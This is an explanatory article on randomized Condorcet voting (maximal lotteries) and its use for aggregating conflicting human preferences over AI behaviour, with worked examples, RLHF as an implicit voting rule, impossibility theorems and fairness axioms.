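# Randomized Condorcet voting rules for aggregating preferences over AI behaviour

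## Why can a vote on an AI's behaviour fail to name a winner?

Randomized Condorcet voting is a method for making one decision for people who disagree. Each voter ranks the options, and the method compares the options two at a time by majority vote. It then picks the outcome at random, with probabilities that depend on those majorities. Researchers call this set of probabilities a maximal lottery. The method belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one collective decision, which grew out of an eighteenth-century argument between the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda over how to run elections. The method has only recently been applied to AI. A language model serves people who disagree about how it should behave, and whoever trains it has to turn their conflicting judgments into one pattern of behaviour.

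Giving everyone a separate model would avoid some of these conflicts. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a group of friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up for the evening. The paper also notes that a government that wants one system for all its citizens cannot split the country, and that several systems with different aims may come into conflict. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem arises whenever a system's decisions affect more than one person. One of its test cases is the allocation of donated kidneys, where a personal model for each citizen would not resolve the conflict because each kidney can go to only one patient.

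### What people can vote on

Someone has to decide what the options are in a vote on a language model's behaviour, unlike in a mayoral election, where the list of candidates is short and known to everyone. Each option could in principle be one possible setting of the network's parameters, but Conitzer and colleagues dismiss this as intractable. More often, an option is a single response, and developers draw a few answers to the same prompt from the model and ask people which they prefer. An option can also be a written principle, such as a rule that the model should not take sides on contested political questions, or a whole constitution, meaning a document of such principles that a developer trains the model to follow. Conitzer and colleagues add another option, a probability distribution over responses. Language models already produce their answers partly at random, and on a controversial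 question fairness may count against giving everyone the same answer.

Voting on principles one at a time can give a different result from voting on whole documents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example, due to Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker, with thirteen voters and three proposals. One voter supports all three proposals. Three voters support two each, and each of them supports a different pair. The other nine support exactly one, with three voters for each proposal. Every proposal then fails by seven votes to six. If the proposals were draft principles for an AI, the group would end up with an empty constitution, although every voter wanted at least one of the principles. A vote on complete drafts avoids this but needs a very long ballot, because ten principles that can each be in or out make 1,024 possible drafts.

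### Voting rules that nobody chose

AI developers seldom hold anything like an election. The standard way to use people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a separate model, the reward model, to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one response to the other. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

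If the raters agree apart from occasional slips, fitting a reward model to their judgements is ordinary statistical estimation. If they hold different values, the model has to balance them, and a procedure that turns conflicting preferences into one verdict is a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify the rule in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks responses by the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. This is because the best-fitting scores predict the same average win rate for each response as it had among the raters. A response with a higher average win rate therefore gets a higher score, and that average is its Borda count on a different scale.

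The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. Real reward models have neither, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a simple reward model scores one response above another that every rater prefers. Many developers also discard the vote counts before training and keep only the majority verdict for each pair of responses. This replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which counts how many one-to-one contests each option wins.

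An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find the same pattern in learned auctions, ranking systems and language models. Developers train these systems on many people's signals "whether or not designers acknowledge their implicit social-choice content". Writing a constitution also involves social choice, because somebody has to decide which principles go in. A company that writes the document alone has picked a rule under which only its own ranking counts.

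### One prompt and three responses

Suppose a user asks a model for a one-sided political essay. The model could do one of three things:

- A: write the essay as asked.
- B: write the essay and attach the opposing case.
- C: decline, and offer a neutral summary of the debate.

One hundred voters rank these options. Their rankings taken together make up a profile.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
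|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | A | B | C |
| 31 | C | A | B |
| 42 | B | C | A |

All three rankings are reasonable. The 27 want the model to do what users ask, and object more the further it departs from that. The 42 want both sides heard and prefer a neutral summary to advocacy. The 31 would like the model to stay out of politics, but if it must write the essay, they would rather it did so without adding a lecture.

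In one-to-one votes, A beats B by 58 to 42, B beats C by 69 to 31, and C beats A by 73 to 27. The majority margin of one option over another is the number of voters who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other, so the margins are 16 for A over B, 38 for B over C and 46 for C over A. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote. There is none here because each option loses to another. Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the three majorities consist of different people, so the majority results can still form a cycle.

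The options have a natural order, from full compliance (A) through a compromise (B) to refusal (C). Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that, on either side of each voter's favourite, the voter likes options less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed that majorities cannot form a circle when preferences are single-peaked. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that the rankings behind Condorcet's paradox, which are the three in the table, cannot be placed on a line this way. The middle option on any such line would be nobody's last choice, but A, B and C each come last for some voters. Only the 31 voters who put the compromise last have a ranking that doesn't fit the natural order. If they had ranked C over B over A, B would have beaten A by 73 to 27 and C by 69 to 31, and so won the vote.

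When there is no Condorcet winner, majority voting can still rule some options out. The Smith set is the smallest set of options whose members all beat everything outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that option. In the example, it contains A, B and C. If we add a fourth option that every voter ranks last, such as an insult in place of an essay, the Smith set stays the same. Majority votes exclude the insult but cannot determine a winner among the other three.

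### What the usual rules do with the circle

Most voting rules name a winner here anyway, and four well-known ones name the same winner.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | B 42, C 31, A 27 | B |
| Instant runoff (drop the option with the fewest first places, pass on its votes, repeat) | A drops out; B then beats C by 69 to 31 | B |
| Borda | B 111, C 104, A 85 | B |
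| Schulze | B over C over A | B |

Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, counts more than 200 organisations that use his method, including the Debian software project. He also lists Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups whose members disagree, as a tool that uses it. The method uses chains of one-to-one contests as well as single contests. A chain leads from one option to another through any number of others, and it is as strong as its weakest link. Option X finishes above option Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain back. In the example, A beats B directly with strength 16. The chain back runs from B to C with a margin of 38 and from C to A with a margin of 46, so its strength is 38, and B finishes above A. Likewise, B finishes above C, 38 to 16. The final ranking contradicts only the narrowest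 of the three majorities, the one for A over B.

With these voters, idealised RLHF would rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count. If raters compare every pair equally often, a reward model fitted to their judgments scores B highest, then C, then A, and training pushes the language model towards B. If the reward model were fitted to the majority's choice in each pair instead, it would give all three responses the same score, because each wins one contest and loses one.

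Of the 100 voters, 58 prefer A to B, the option that all four rules elect. That is uncomfortable, but it does not show that the rules are wrong, because any single winner faces a majority that prefers something else. 73 voters prefer C to A, and 69 prefer B to C, so the majority against B is the smallest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on voting reports a different argument from Donald Saari, a mathematician who defends the Borda count. He argues that when equal numbers of voters hold each of the three rankings in a cycle, their opinions are perfectly symmetrical and should cancel out. Removing 27 voters from each row of the table leaves 15 who rank B first and 4 who rank C first, which makes B the obvious choice.

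This is acceptable only if the cancellation is legitimate. Anyone who thinks a Condorcet winner should always win has to reject it, because Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that adding such a symmetrical group can change the result under any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

The usual voting rules also do not always agree. Conitzer and colleagues construct a profile of 23 voters, also with a majority cycle, in which three rules elect three different options. The rules are instant runoff, the Borda count and ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in a cycle. Someone who knew the ballots and could choose the rule could therefore choose the winner. The rules can disagree even without a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia's voting entry gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which the Condorcet winner, the Borda winner and the plurality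 winner are all different.

### Two impossibility theorems

A better rule might seem to be the answer. Two theorems limit what such a rule could achieve.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that take a ranking from each of a fixed, finite group of voters and return a ranking for the whole group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on such a rule:

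- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- No single voter's preferences prevail whatever everyone else thinks.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two against each other.

Arrow proved that with more than two options no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails because it can produce a circle instead of a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking but fails the last condition, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the running example, it places B above A by 111 points to 85. If every voter moved C to the bottom and kept A and B in the same order, the result would reverse, with A above B by 158 points to 142.

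Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, with no information on how strongly anyone feels, because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. It doesn't apply to rules under which voters grade the options. It also assumes that the rule must work for every combination of rankings, and majority voting avoids the problem where preferences are reliably single-peaked. A similar theorem applies when the rule has to pick only one winner instead of producing a full ranking. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that anyone who works with rankings has to weaken the independence condition.

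In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if a rule picks exactly one winner from the voters' rankings and at least three options can win, then either one voter dictates the result or there is some situation in which a voter gets a better outcome by submitting a false ranking. In the running example, the 31 voters who favour C can do this under all four rules. If they all rank A first and C second, then A, which they prefer to B, wins under plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Schulze. Under instant runoff, only three of them need to do so, because C then drops out before A and the remaining C votes pass to A.

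False reports are just as easy in AI feedback. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three evaluators who rate a response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the system averages the ratings, an honest 3 gives an average of 5, while a dishonest 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what that evaluator wants. The median is 6 either way. Using the median is strategyproof here, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, as long as each evaluator cares only about how close the result is to their honest rating. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that voters may rank the options in any order.

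### Leaving the circle by chance

The problem is easiest to see when the three groups in the table are the same size. Suppose a rule names A the winner. If we relabel the options on every ballot, so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A, a rule that treats all options alike must now name B. But the relabelling only moves the three rankings around among the groups, so each ranking still appears on the same number of ballots, and a rule that treats all voters alike must still name A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an argument of this kind to show that no rule that always names a single winner can be fair to both voters and options. Choosing one requires something outside the ballots, such as a chairman's casting vote or alphabetical order.

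A lottery, which in social choice theory means a probability distribution over the options, needs no such help. If each option has a one-in-three chance, the relabelling changes nothing and the contradiction disappears. Voters do not have to compare probabilities, because the rule can compute the lottery from ordinary rankings. Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem do not directly apply to such a rule, since it returns neither a ranking nor a certain winner, but Gibbard later proved a counterpart for rules that use chance.

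Equal chances would be hard to defend for the actual 100 voters, because their majorities differ a good deal in size. Maximal lotteries set the probabilities by a test that extends the idea of a Condorcet winner. If one option is drawn from the maximal lottery and another from any rival lottery, at least as many voters must, on average, prefer the first option as prefer the second.

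## How does a maximal lottery turn ballots into probabilities?

The only information this test needs from the ballots is the majority margins. A ranking can be rewritten as a table of one-to-one verdicts, with +1 where the voter prefers the option in the row to the option in the column, −1 where the voter prefers the reverse, and 0 on the diagonal. Brandt (2026), in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility*, adds these tables up over all voters. The sum is the margin matrix, M. For the hundred voters who disagreed about the one-sided essay, it looks like this:

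| | A (write it) | B (add the other side) | C (decline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 16 | −46 |
| **B** | −16 | 0 | 38 |
| **C** | 46 | −38 | 0 |

The entry M(x, y) is the margin of row option x over column option y, so M(y, x) is the same number with the opposite sign.

A lottery p gives each option x a probability p(x). Suppose we draw x from p and, independently, y from a rival lottery q. The expected margin of the first draw over the second is

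p′Mq = Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of options and p′ is p written as a row. The lottery p is maximal if p′Mq is at least 0 for every lottery q. There are infinitely many rivals, but it is enough to check the single options, because the result against a mixture is an average of the results against its parts. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, therefore define a maximal lottery by the shorter condition p′M ≥ 0, which has one inequality for each option.

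### A game with two players

Rivest and Shen (2010) describe the same condition as a game in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*. Two players each secretly name an option, and a player who names x against y wins M(x, y) points from the other. The players represent two voting rules, not voters, and each tries to name the outcome that more people prefer. With the essay voters, naming A wins 16 points from an opponent who names B and loses 46 to one who names C. This is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, so a player who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who notices. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing at random that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

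A maximal lottery always exists. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the most that one player can guarantee on average by choosing at random equals the least to which the other can hold them (the minimax theorem). Call that amount v. Here both players have the same moves and payoffs, so the second player can also guarantee v, which means holding the first player to −v. Then v equals −v, so v is 0. Some lottery therefore guarantees at least 0 points on average, which makes it maximal. This argument works for any number of options, however the majorities conflict.

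If there is a Condorcet winner, a player who always names it never loses points and gains points whenever the opponent names anything else. The maximal lottery therefore gives the Condorcet winner probability 1.

There may be more than one maximal lottery when majorities tie. If two options split the voters 50 to 50, every mixture of them is maximal. With an odd number of voters and no ties in their rankings, there is exactly one, as Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved in 1997. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, adds that profiles with several maximal lotteries become vanishingly rare as the number of voters grows. They are less rare in small groups. In a later version of their paper, Rivest and Shen simulated 10,000 elections with 100 voters and five candidates, and only about 77% had a unique maximal lottery. For the others, they propose the most balanced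 maximal lottery, whose squared probabilities have the smallest sum.

### Solving the example

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The lottery must not lose to any single option, which gives three conditions:

- against A: 46c − 16b ≥ 0
- against B: 16a − 38c ≥ 0
- against C: 38b − 46a ≥ 0

None of the probabilities can be zero. If c were zero, the condition against A would force b to be zero, and the condition against C would then force a to be zero, but the three must add up to 1. The other two cases fail in the same way. All three conditions must also hold with equality. Any lottery scores exactly 0 against itself, so a surplus against one option would require a loss against another, which the conditions rule out. So 16b = 46c and 16a = 38c, which makes a, b and c proportional to 38, 46 and 16. These numbers add up to 100, so the lottery is A 38%, B 46% and C 16%. This is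 the only solution, even though the number of voters is even.

| Rival | Expected margin of the lottery over it |
|---|---|
| A | 0.46 × (−16) + 0.16 × 46 = −7.36 + 7.36 = 0 |
| B | 0.38 × 16 + 0.16 × (−38) = 6.08 − 6.08 = 0 |
| C | 0.38 × (−46) + 0.46 × 38 = −17.48 + 17.48 = 0 |

In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, because the lottery must not lose on average to any single option. C beats A by 46, the largest margin in the cycle, and only B beats C, so the lottery needs a lot of B to avoid losing to C. It also needs some C to avoid losing to A, but A beats B only narrowly, so 16% is enough. Oddly, if more voters came to prefer B to C, A's probability would rise rather than B's.

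The zeros in the table are averages over voters, so a majority can still prefer a particular outcome to the lottery. Suppose each voter compares the lottery with getting A for certain, and considers only whether a draw is more likely to be better or worse than A. The 27 who rank A first prefer A. The 31 who rank C first and A second also prefer A, since a draw gives them something better 16% of the time and something worse 46% of the time. So 58 of the 100 voters prefer A to the lottery. The expected margin is still zero because the other 42 rank A last and get something better in 62% of draws, while the 31 prefer A only slightly. Brandt notes that this is unavoidable when there is no Condorcet winner, because for any lottery, some majority of voters who compare lotteries in this way will prefer another outcome.

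With more options, a computer solves the same kind of inequalities by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Rivest and Shen first add a constant to every entry of M to make them all positive (47 would do here). They then find the non-negative weights with the smallest total that score at least 1 against every option. Multiplying these weights by the constant gives the probabilities.

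Standard software can easily compute the probabilities, even for large ballots. A vote on every constitution that ten draft principles allow would have 1,024 unknown probabilities. Collecting the preferences would be much harder, because M would contain 523,776 separate margins and somebody would have to find out what the voters think about each pair.

Rivest and Shen suggest making the draw by rolling ten-sided dice at a public ceremony. Two dice are enough for the essay, with 00 to 37 standing for A, 38 to 83 for B and 84 to 99 for C. A developer choosing a constitution would draw once. Brandt points out that the probabilities can also serve as shares of something divisible, such as time or a budget. When choosing responses, a model that gets the same request many times could therefore write the plain essay in 38% of conversations, add the opposing case in 46% and decline in 16%.

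### Counting voters or counting victories

A second version of the rule ignores the size of the majorities. It replaces every positive entry of M with +1 and every negative entry with −1, then finds a maximal lottery in the same way. *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System* (Hoang, 2017) uses this version. In the margin version, one lottery beats another if, on average, more voters prefer its draw to the other's draw than the reverse. In Hoang's version, its draw must be more likely to win a majority vote against the other's draw than to lose one, and a 51 to 49 win counts as much as a 99 to 1 win.

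The essay voters come from Hoang's paper, which contains a misprint. The paper calls A, B and C x, y and z, and gives the ranking of the 42 voters as y over x over z. With that ranking, x would beat both other options. The cycle that Hoang then analyses requires y over z over x. With the corrected ranking, every option wins one contest and loses one, so the sign version gives each a probability of one third.

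A third way to use chance is random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and selects that voter's first choice. An option's probability is therefore the share of voters who rank it first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery, margin version | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Maximal lottery, sign version | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% |
| Random dictatorship | 27% | 42% | 31% |

C gets almost twice the probability under random dictatorship as under the margin version, because the 31 voters who rank it first count in full, regardless of how the others rank it. The contrast is sharper in Brandt's example with five voters. Two voters rank a over b over c, two rank b over c over a, and one ranks c over a over b. Random dictatorship gives a and b 40% each and c 20%. The margin version gives a 60% and the other two 20% each, since b's win over c is the largest in the cycle and a beats b. The difference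 is even clearer with only two options. If 51 voters out of 100 prefer one of them, random dictatorship chooses it with probability 51%, while either version of the maximal lottery chooses it for certain.

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, treat the margin and sign versions as members of a family defined by Peter Fishburn. Each member applies an increasing function to the margins before solving the game, and steeper functions give large majorities more weight. Cubing the margins, for instance, would give A about 35%, B 62% and C 3%. The choice of function can matter a great deal. Brandl and colleagues cite an example by Bhaskar Dutta and Laslier in which no option has a chance of being chosen under both the sign and margin versions.

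Small changes in opinion shift the margin version's probabilities gradually, except when they cross a tie. Suppose some of the 27 voters who rank A first swap A and B on their ballots. After seven swaps, A beats B by only 2, and the margin version gives B about 53%. After nine, B beats both of its rivals and gets 100%. The sign version makes a larger jump, from a third to 100%.

The sign version has the advantage of needing only the winner of each contest. AI developers who have discarded the vote counts can therefore still use it, but not the margin version.

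Hoang also shows what happens when several options share one place in the cycle. In the essay example, suppose the model can decline in three ways, each with a slightly different neutral summary. Each summary beats A and loses to B, as C did, and the three also form a cycle among themselves. A and B keep a third each, and each summary gets a ninth, so declining still has a total probability of a third. A lottery with equal chances for all five options would have raised that to three fifths.

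### Reaching the lottery one comparison at a time

So far somebody has had to collect the rankings and compute the result. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe a procedure that does neither. It needs an urn of balls, each labelled with an option, and it doesn't matter which labels the balls have at the start. In each round:

1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls.
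2. The option the voter prefers becomes the decision for that round.
3. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winning option and puts both balls back.

With a small probability r, called the mutation rate, the round instead consists of drawing one ball and giving it a random label.

If the urn held mostly A balls, the number of C balls would grow, because most voters prefer C to A. More C balls would then lead to more B balls, and more B balls to more A balls. At 38% A, 46% B and 16% C, the expected gains and losses of each label cancel out. For example, an A ball is paired with a B ball more often than with a C ball, in the ratio 46 to 16, but A beats B by a margin of only 16 and loses to C by 46.

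Brandl and Brandt prove that if r is small enough and there are enough balls, the contents of the urn stay close to a maximal lottery in most rounds, and so does the record of decisions. The process needs relabelling, because without it an urn with equal numbers of each label would pick winners in proportion to their Borda counts. It also needs random mutations, because without them all labels but one eventually disappear for good. If r is positive but too small for the size of the urn, the urn still spends most of its time filled with a single label.

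They also simulated 1,000 rounds of the process for 900 voters, using 50 balls and r = 0.02. In one profile, two thirds of the voters preferred the Condorcet winner to each rival. From round 177 onwards, at least 45 of the balls carried the winner's label in all but three rounds. By round 177 the process had consulted only 160 voters. The number of voters does not affect the speed, so nine million people with the same mix of opinions would also have needed only a few hundred comparisons.

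Cycles take far more work. For three equal groups in a cycle, Brandl and Brandt used 5,000 balls, r = 0.04 and 500,000 rounds. The urn started with only one label, moved towards a third of each, and mostly stayed near that mix. For a profile with four options, whose maximal lottery is 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 0, they used 50,000 balls, r = 0.01 and ten million rounds. These settings were chosen for a demonstration and are not minimum requirements, but they suggest that the procedure saves the most work when there is a Condorcet winner, which is when the lottery is least needed. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that after any finite number of rounds a poor option may have won too often.

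Voters in the urn process compare two options at a time, as raters do in RLHF. They can join, leave or change their minds, because the process moves towards the lottery for their current preferences. Brandl and Brandt point out that the group can let the comparisons run for a while before it draws a winner. A constitution would need this, since deciding on one in every round would be absurd. If a majority of all voters decides each comparison, instead of one random voter, the urn approaches the sign version of the lottery.

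### One rule under many names

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the sign version in 1965. Fishburn came up with the idea independently, named maximal lotteries and studied them in detail in a 1984 paper. Others later rediscovered the rule, including the political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover in 1992, Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton in economics in 1993, and David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan in mathematics. All three groups used the sign version. The computer scientists Rivest and Shen used the margins, and wrote in April 2010 that, to their surprise, their "GT method" appeared to be new. The later version of their paper presents the method as a special case of Fishburn's lotteries and credits Kreweras with the first mention.

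Hoang introduced his own name for the sign version in a 2014 report, *The randomized Condorcet voting system*. He and Rémi Peyre popularized the idea in France as the *scrutin de Condorcet randomisé*, partly through Hoang's YouTube videos. According to Brandl and colleagues, the voting website Pnyx, run from the Technical University of Munich, uses the margin version, although Hoang mentions it as a working implementation of his system. They say a French-language site offers the sign version.

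Recent theoretical work mostly uses the margins. One reason is a theorem in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) showing that the margin version is the only rule that meets two consistency conditions. Machine learning researchers have arrived at the same mathematics while working on other problems. Brandt (2022), in slides for *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, lists two of their names for it: "von Neumann winner", from work on algorithms that learn from paired comparisons, and "Nash averaging", from the evaluation of game-playing programs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses the older name, "maximal lotteries", and applies the margin version to rank AI agents.

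## Which standards of fair aggregation does it meet, and which does it break?

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a rule's results must satisfy for every possible set of ballots. Maximal lotteries meet most of the standard axioms, though the sign version meets fewer than the margin version. Unless otherwise stated, "maximal lotteries" below means the margin version.

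### Majorities and unanimous voters

Condorcet consistency requires a rule to choose the Condorcet winner with certainty whenever one exists. If one draft constitution beats every other draft in one-to-one votes, the developer has to adopt it. Both versions of the maximal lottery meet this condition, but the Borda count and idealised RLHF don't. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, although a majority ranks blue first. The maximal lottery gives blue 100%. Anyone who thinks the other two people should get some share of the outcome will reject this condition.

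When there is no Condorcet winner, a rule can still be required to choose only from the Smith set. Maximal lotteries always do. If a lottery gave some probability to options outside the set, a rival lottery could drop those options and scale up the rest. The rival would tie with the original on average when the original drew an option from inside the set, and would win a majority whenever the original drew one from outside. The original would therefore lose on average, so it could not be maximal.

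Maura-Rivero and colleagues think this condition suits language models better than Condorcet consistency. No single summary of the French Revolution is likely to beat every other summary, but a group of good summaries might beat everything outside the group. The condition helps only if the Smith set is small, and a cycle can bring bad responses into the set. In the essay vote, suppose the model could also write A′, the same essay as A with a factual error, which every voter ranks just below A. A′ still beats B by 58 to 42, and B is in the Smith set, so A′ is too.

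In its basic form, efficiency requires that an option get no probability if there is another option that every voter prefers to it, which excludes A′. The maximal lottery meets this condition, giving A′ no probability and leaving the other three probabilities unchanged.

A stronger form of efficiency requires that no other lottery be at least as good for every voter and better for someone. Whether a lottery meets this standard depends on how voters compare lotteries. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, assume pairwise comparison preferences, under which a voter prefers lottery p to lottery q if they are more likely to prefer the outcome drawn from p to the one drawn from q than the reverse. A maximal lottery is efficient for such voters, because any lottery that was better for someone and worse for nobody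 would have a positive expected margin over it, which the definition of a maximal lottery rules out.

Random dictatorship fails this test. Suppose three voters rank *a* over *b* over *c*, one ranks *b* over *a* over *c*, and one ranks *c* over *a* over *b*. Random dictatorship chooses *a* with 60% probability, and *b* and *c* with 20% each. Choosing *a* for certain would be better for the first three voters. The other two would have no preference, since random dictatorship is as likely to give them something better than *a* as something worse.

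The sign version can fail an even weaker test, which counts a lottery as better for a voter only if it has higher expected utility under every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. Brandl and colleagues give an example with five voters and nine options in which the sign version gives each option a probability of one ninth. Moving the probability from three options to three others would make every voter better off. They prove that the margin version is the only one in Fishburn's family that always passes this test.

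### Merging groups and adding voters

Suppose a developer polls users in two countries on the same draft constitutions and gets the same lottery from each. Reinforcement requires that the pooled ballots give that lottery too. Without this condition, whoever runs the vote could change the result by how they divide the voters.

The margin version meets this standard because merging two groups adds their margin matrices. A lottery that does not lose to any option in either group therefore does not lose to any option in the merged group.

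The sign version discards the sizes of the majorities, so this argument does not work for it. The hundred essay voters and a second group of a hundred provide a counterexample. In the second group, 45 rank A over C over B, 35 rank B over A over C, and 20 rank C over B over A. The two groups' majorities form cycles in opposite directions, so the sign version gives each response a third in both groups. In the merged group, A beats B by 6 and C by 14, so A gets 100%, which breaks reinforcement. The margin version gives the second group A 30%, B 60% and C 10%, which differs from the first group's lottery, so reinforcement does not apply.

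A stricter form of reinforcement allows the merged group to select only lotteries that both groups selected. Maximal lotteries can fail it when merging creates ties. For example, if one group's ballots are the exact reverses of the other's, all the margins cancel and every lottery becomes maximal. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* treats this as a minor exception because profiles with several maximal lotteries are rare.

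Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic voting rule can satisfy both reinforcement and Condorcet consistency. Brandl and Brandt note in their 2026 paper that with three options, nine voters are enough to produce the conflict. Schulze's method always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists, so it must fail reinforcement. The Borda count and random dictatorship satisfy reinforcement but not Condorcet consistency.

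A voting rule satisfies participation if no voter can get a better result by abstaining. People asked to join a consultation on an AI's principles would want this assurance. Hervé Moulin proved that with four or more options, every deterministic rule that always elects the Condorcet winner sometimes violates participation. Maximal lotteries satisfy it for voters with pairwise comparison preferences, who prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome. Suppose the rule selects lottery p when a certain voter takes part and lottery q when she abstains. Then q cannot beat p in the full electorate, and p cannot beat q in the electorate without her. The two electorates differ only by her ballot, so her ballot cannot favour q over p.

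The result depends on how voters compare lotteries. Suppose a 101st person joins the essay vote and ranks A over B over C. The lottery changes from A 38%, B 46% and C 16% to about A 38.6%, B 44.6% and C 16.8%, so this voter's best outcome (A) and worst outcome (C) both become more likely. Under pairwise comparison, the two lotteries are exactly equal for this voter. Under expected utility, the voter loses slightly by voting if their utility for B is at least halfway between their utilities for C and A.

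Random dictatorship satisfies a stricter condition, strict participation, under which every voter gains by voting unless they already have their ideal outcome. Maximal lotteries do not, because adding one ballot often leaves the Condorcet winner unchanged. Brandt and colleagues prove that with four or more options, no rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike satisfies both strict participation and efficiency when voters have pairwise comparison preferences.

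### Copies of an option

Clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other, such as two wordings of the same principle. The clone condition requires that adding a clone of one option does not change any other option's probability of being chosen. Otherwise someone could help or harm a proposal by submitting it twice.

The Borda count fails this standard because adding a near-copy of one option can change the winner. B narrowly wins the essay vote until we add C′, a slightly clumsier version of the neutral summary that every voter ranks just below C. The totals then become C 204, B 180, A 112 and C′ 104. C now wins because it gets an extra point from each voter who ranks it above C′, and all of them do, while only 69 rank B above C′. An idealised reward model would also switch from ranking B first to ranking C first. The maximal lottery does not change, and it gives C′ zero probability.

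Maximal lotteries also meet a stronger condition, composition-consistency, which requires the rule to divide the clones' total probability as it would if they were the only options and everybody voted on them. Random dictatorship meets the basic clone condition but not this one, because it divides the clones' share according to the voters who rank one of them first and ignores everyone else's preferences among the clones.

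### The consistency theorem

Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that the margin version is the only rule that satisfies both reinforcement and composition-consistency, and that no rule without chance can satisfy both. Reinforcement is the defining strength of the Borda count and its relatives, while Condorcet's side of the eighteenth-century argument wanted the majority winner. A rule that uses chance can satisfy reinforcement and also choose the majority winner.

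Proving that maximal lotteries meet the two conditions is easy, but proving that no other rule does is much harder. Suppose another rule met both conditions and, for some profile, chose a lottery that was not maximal. The proof shows that this rule would have to spread probability evenly over the same two or more options for every profile in a region around the one where all rankings are equally common. Close to that profile, however, the two conditions also force the rule to select any Condorcet winner. The rule would then have to return several lotteries across a range of profiles, which the theorem's background assumptions allow only in exceptional cases.

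In their 2026 paper, Brandl and Brandt restate the theorem for finite electorates and examine those assumptions:

- Copying the whole electorate changes nothing.
- If a single voter prefers x to y, the rule does not simply choose y.
- A small group cannot overturn a clear result among a sufficiently large one.
- Adding one suitable voter can always break a tie between lotteries.
- If the rule accepts two lotteries, it also accepts any mixture of them.

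These are mild, and most of them are necessary. Without the second, for example, a rule could reverse every ballot and then compute the maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt leave open whether the first can be dropped. The theorem also needs an unlimited supply of possible options. For a fixed list of five or more options, they construct other rules that meet both conditions, but those rules can only choose lotteries close to maximal.

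The most debatable premise is composition-consistency. Together with reinforcement, it requires the rule to follow the majority, however narrow, whenever there are only two options. Someone who prefers to divide probability in proportion to votes can use random dictatorship, which satisfies both reinforcement and the basic clone condition. If the basic clone condition replaces composition-consistency, the theorem needs Condorcet consistency as an extra axiom to single out maximal lotteries, and anyone who wants proportional shares has already rejected that axiom. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for the margin version over the sign version or cubed margins, but a weaker one against random dictatorship.

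### The escape from Arrow's theorem

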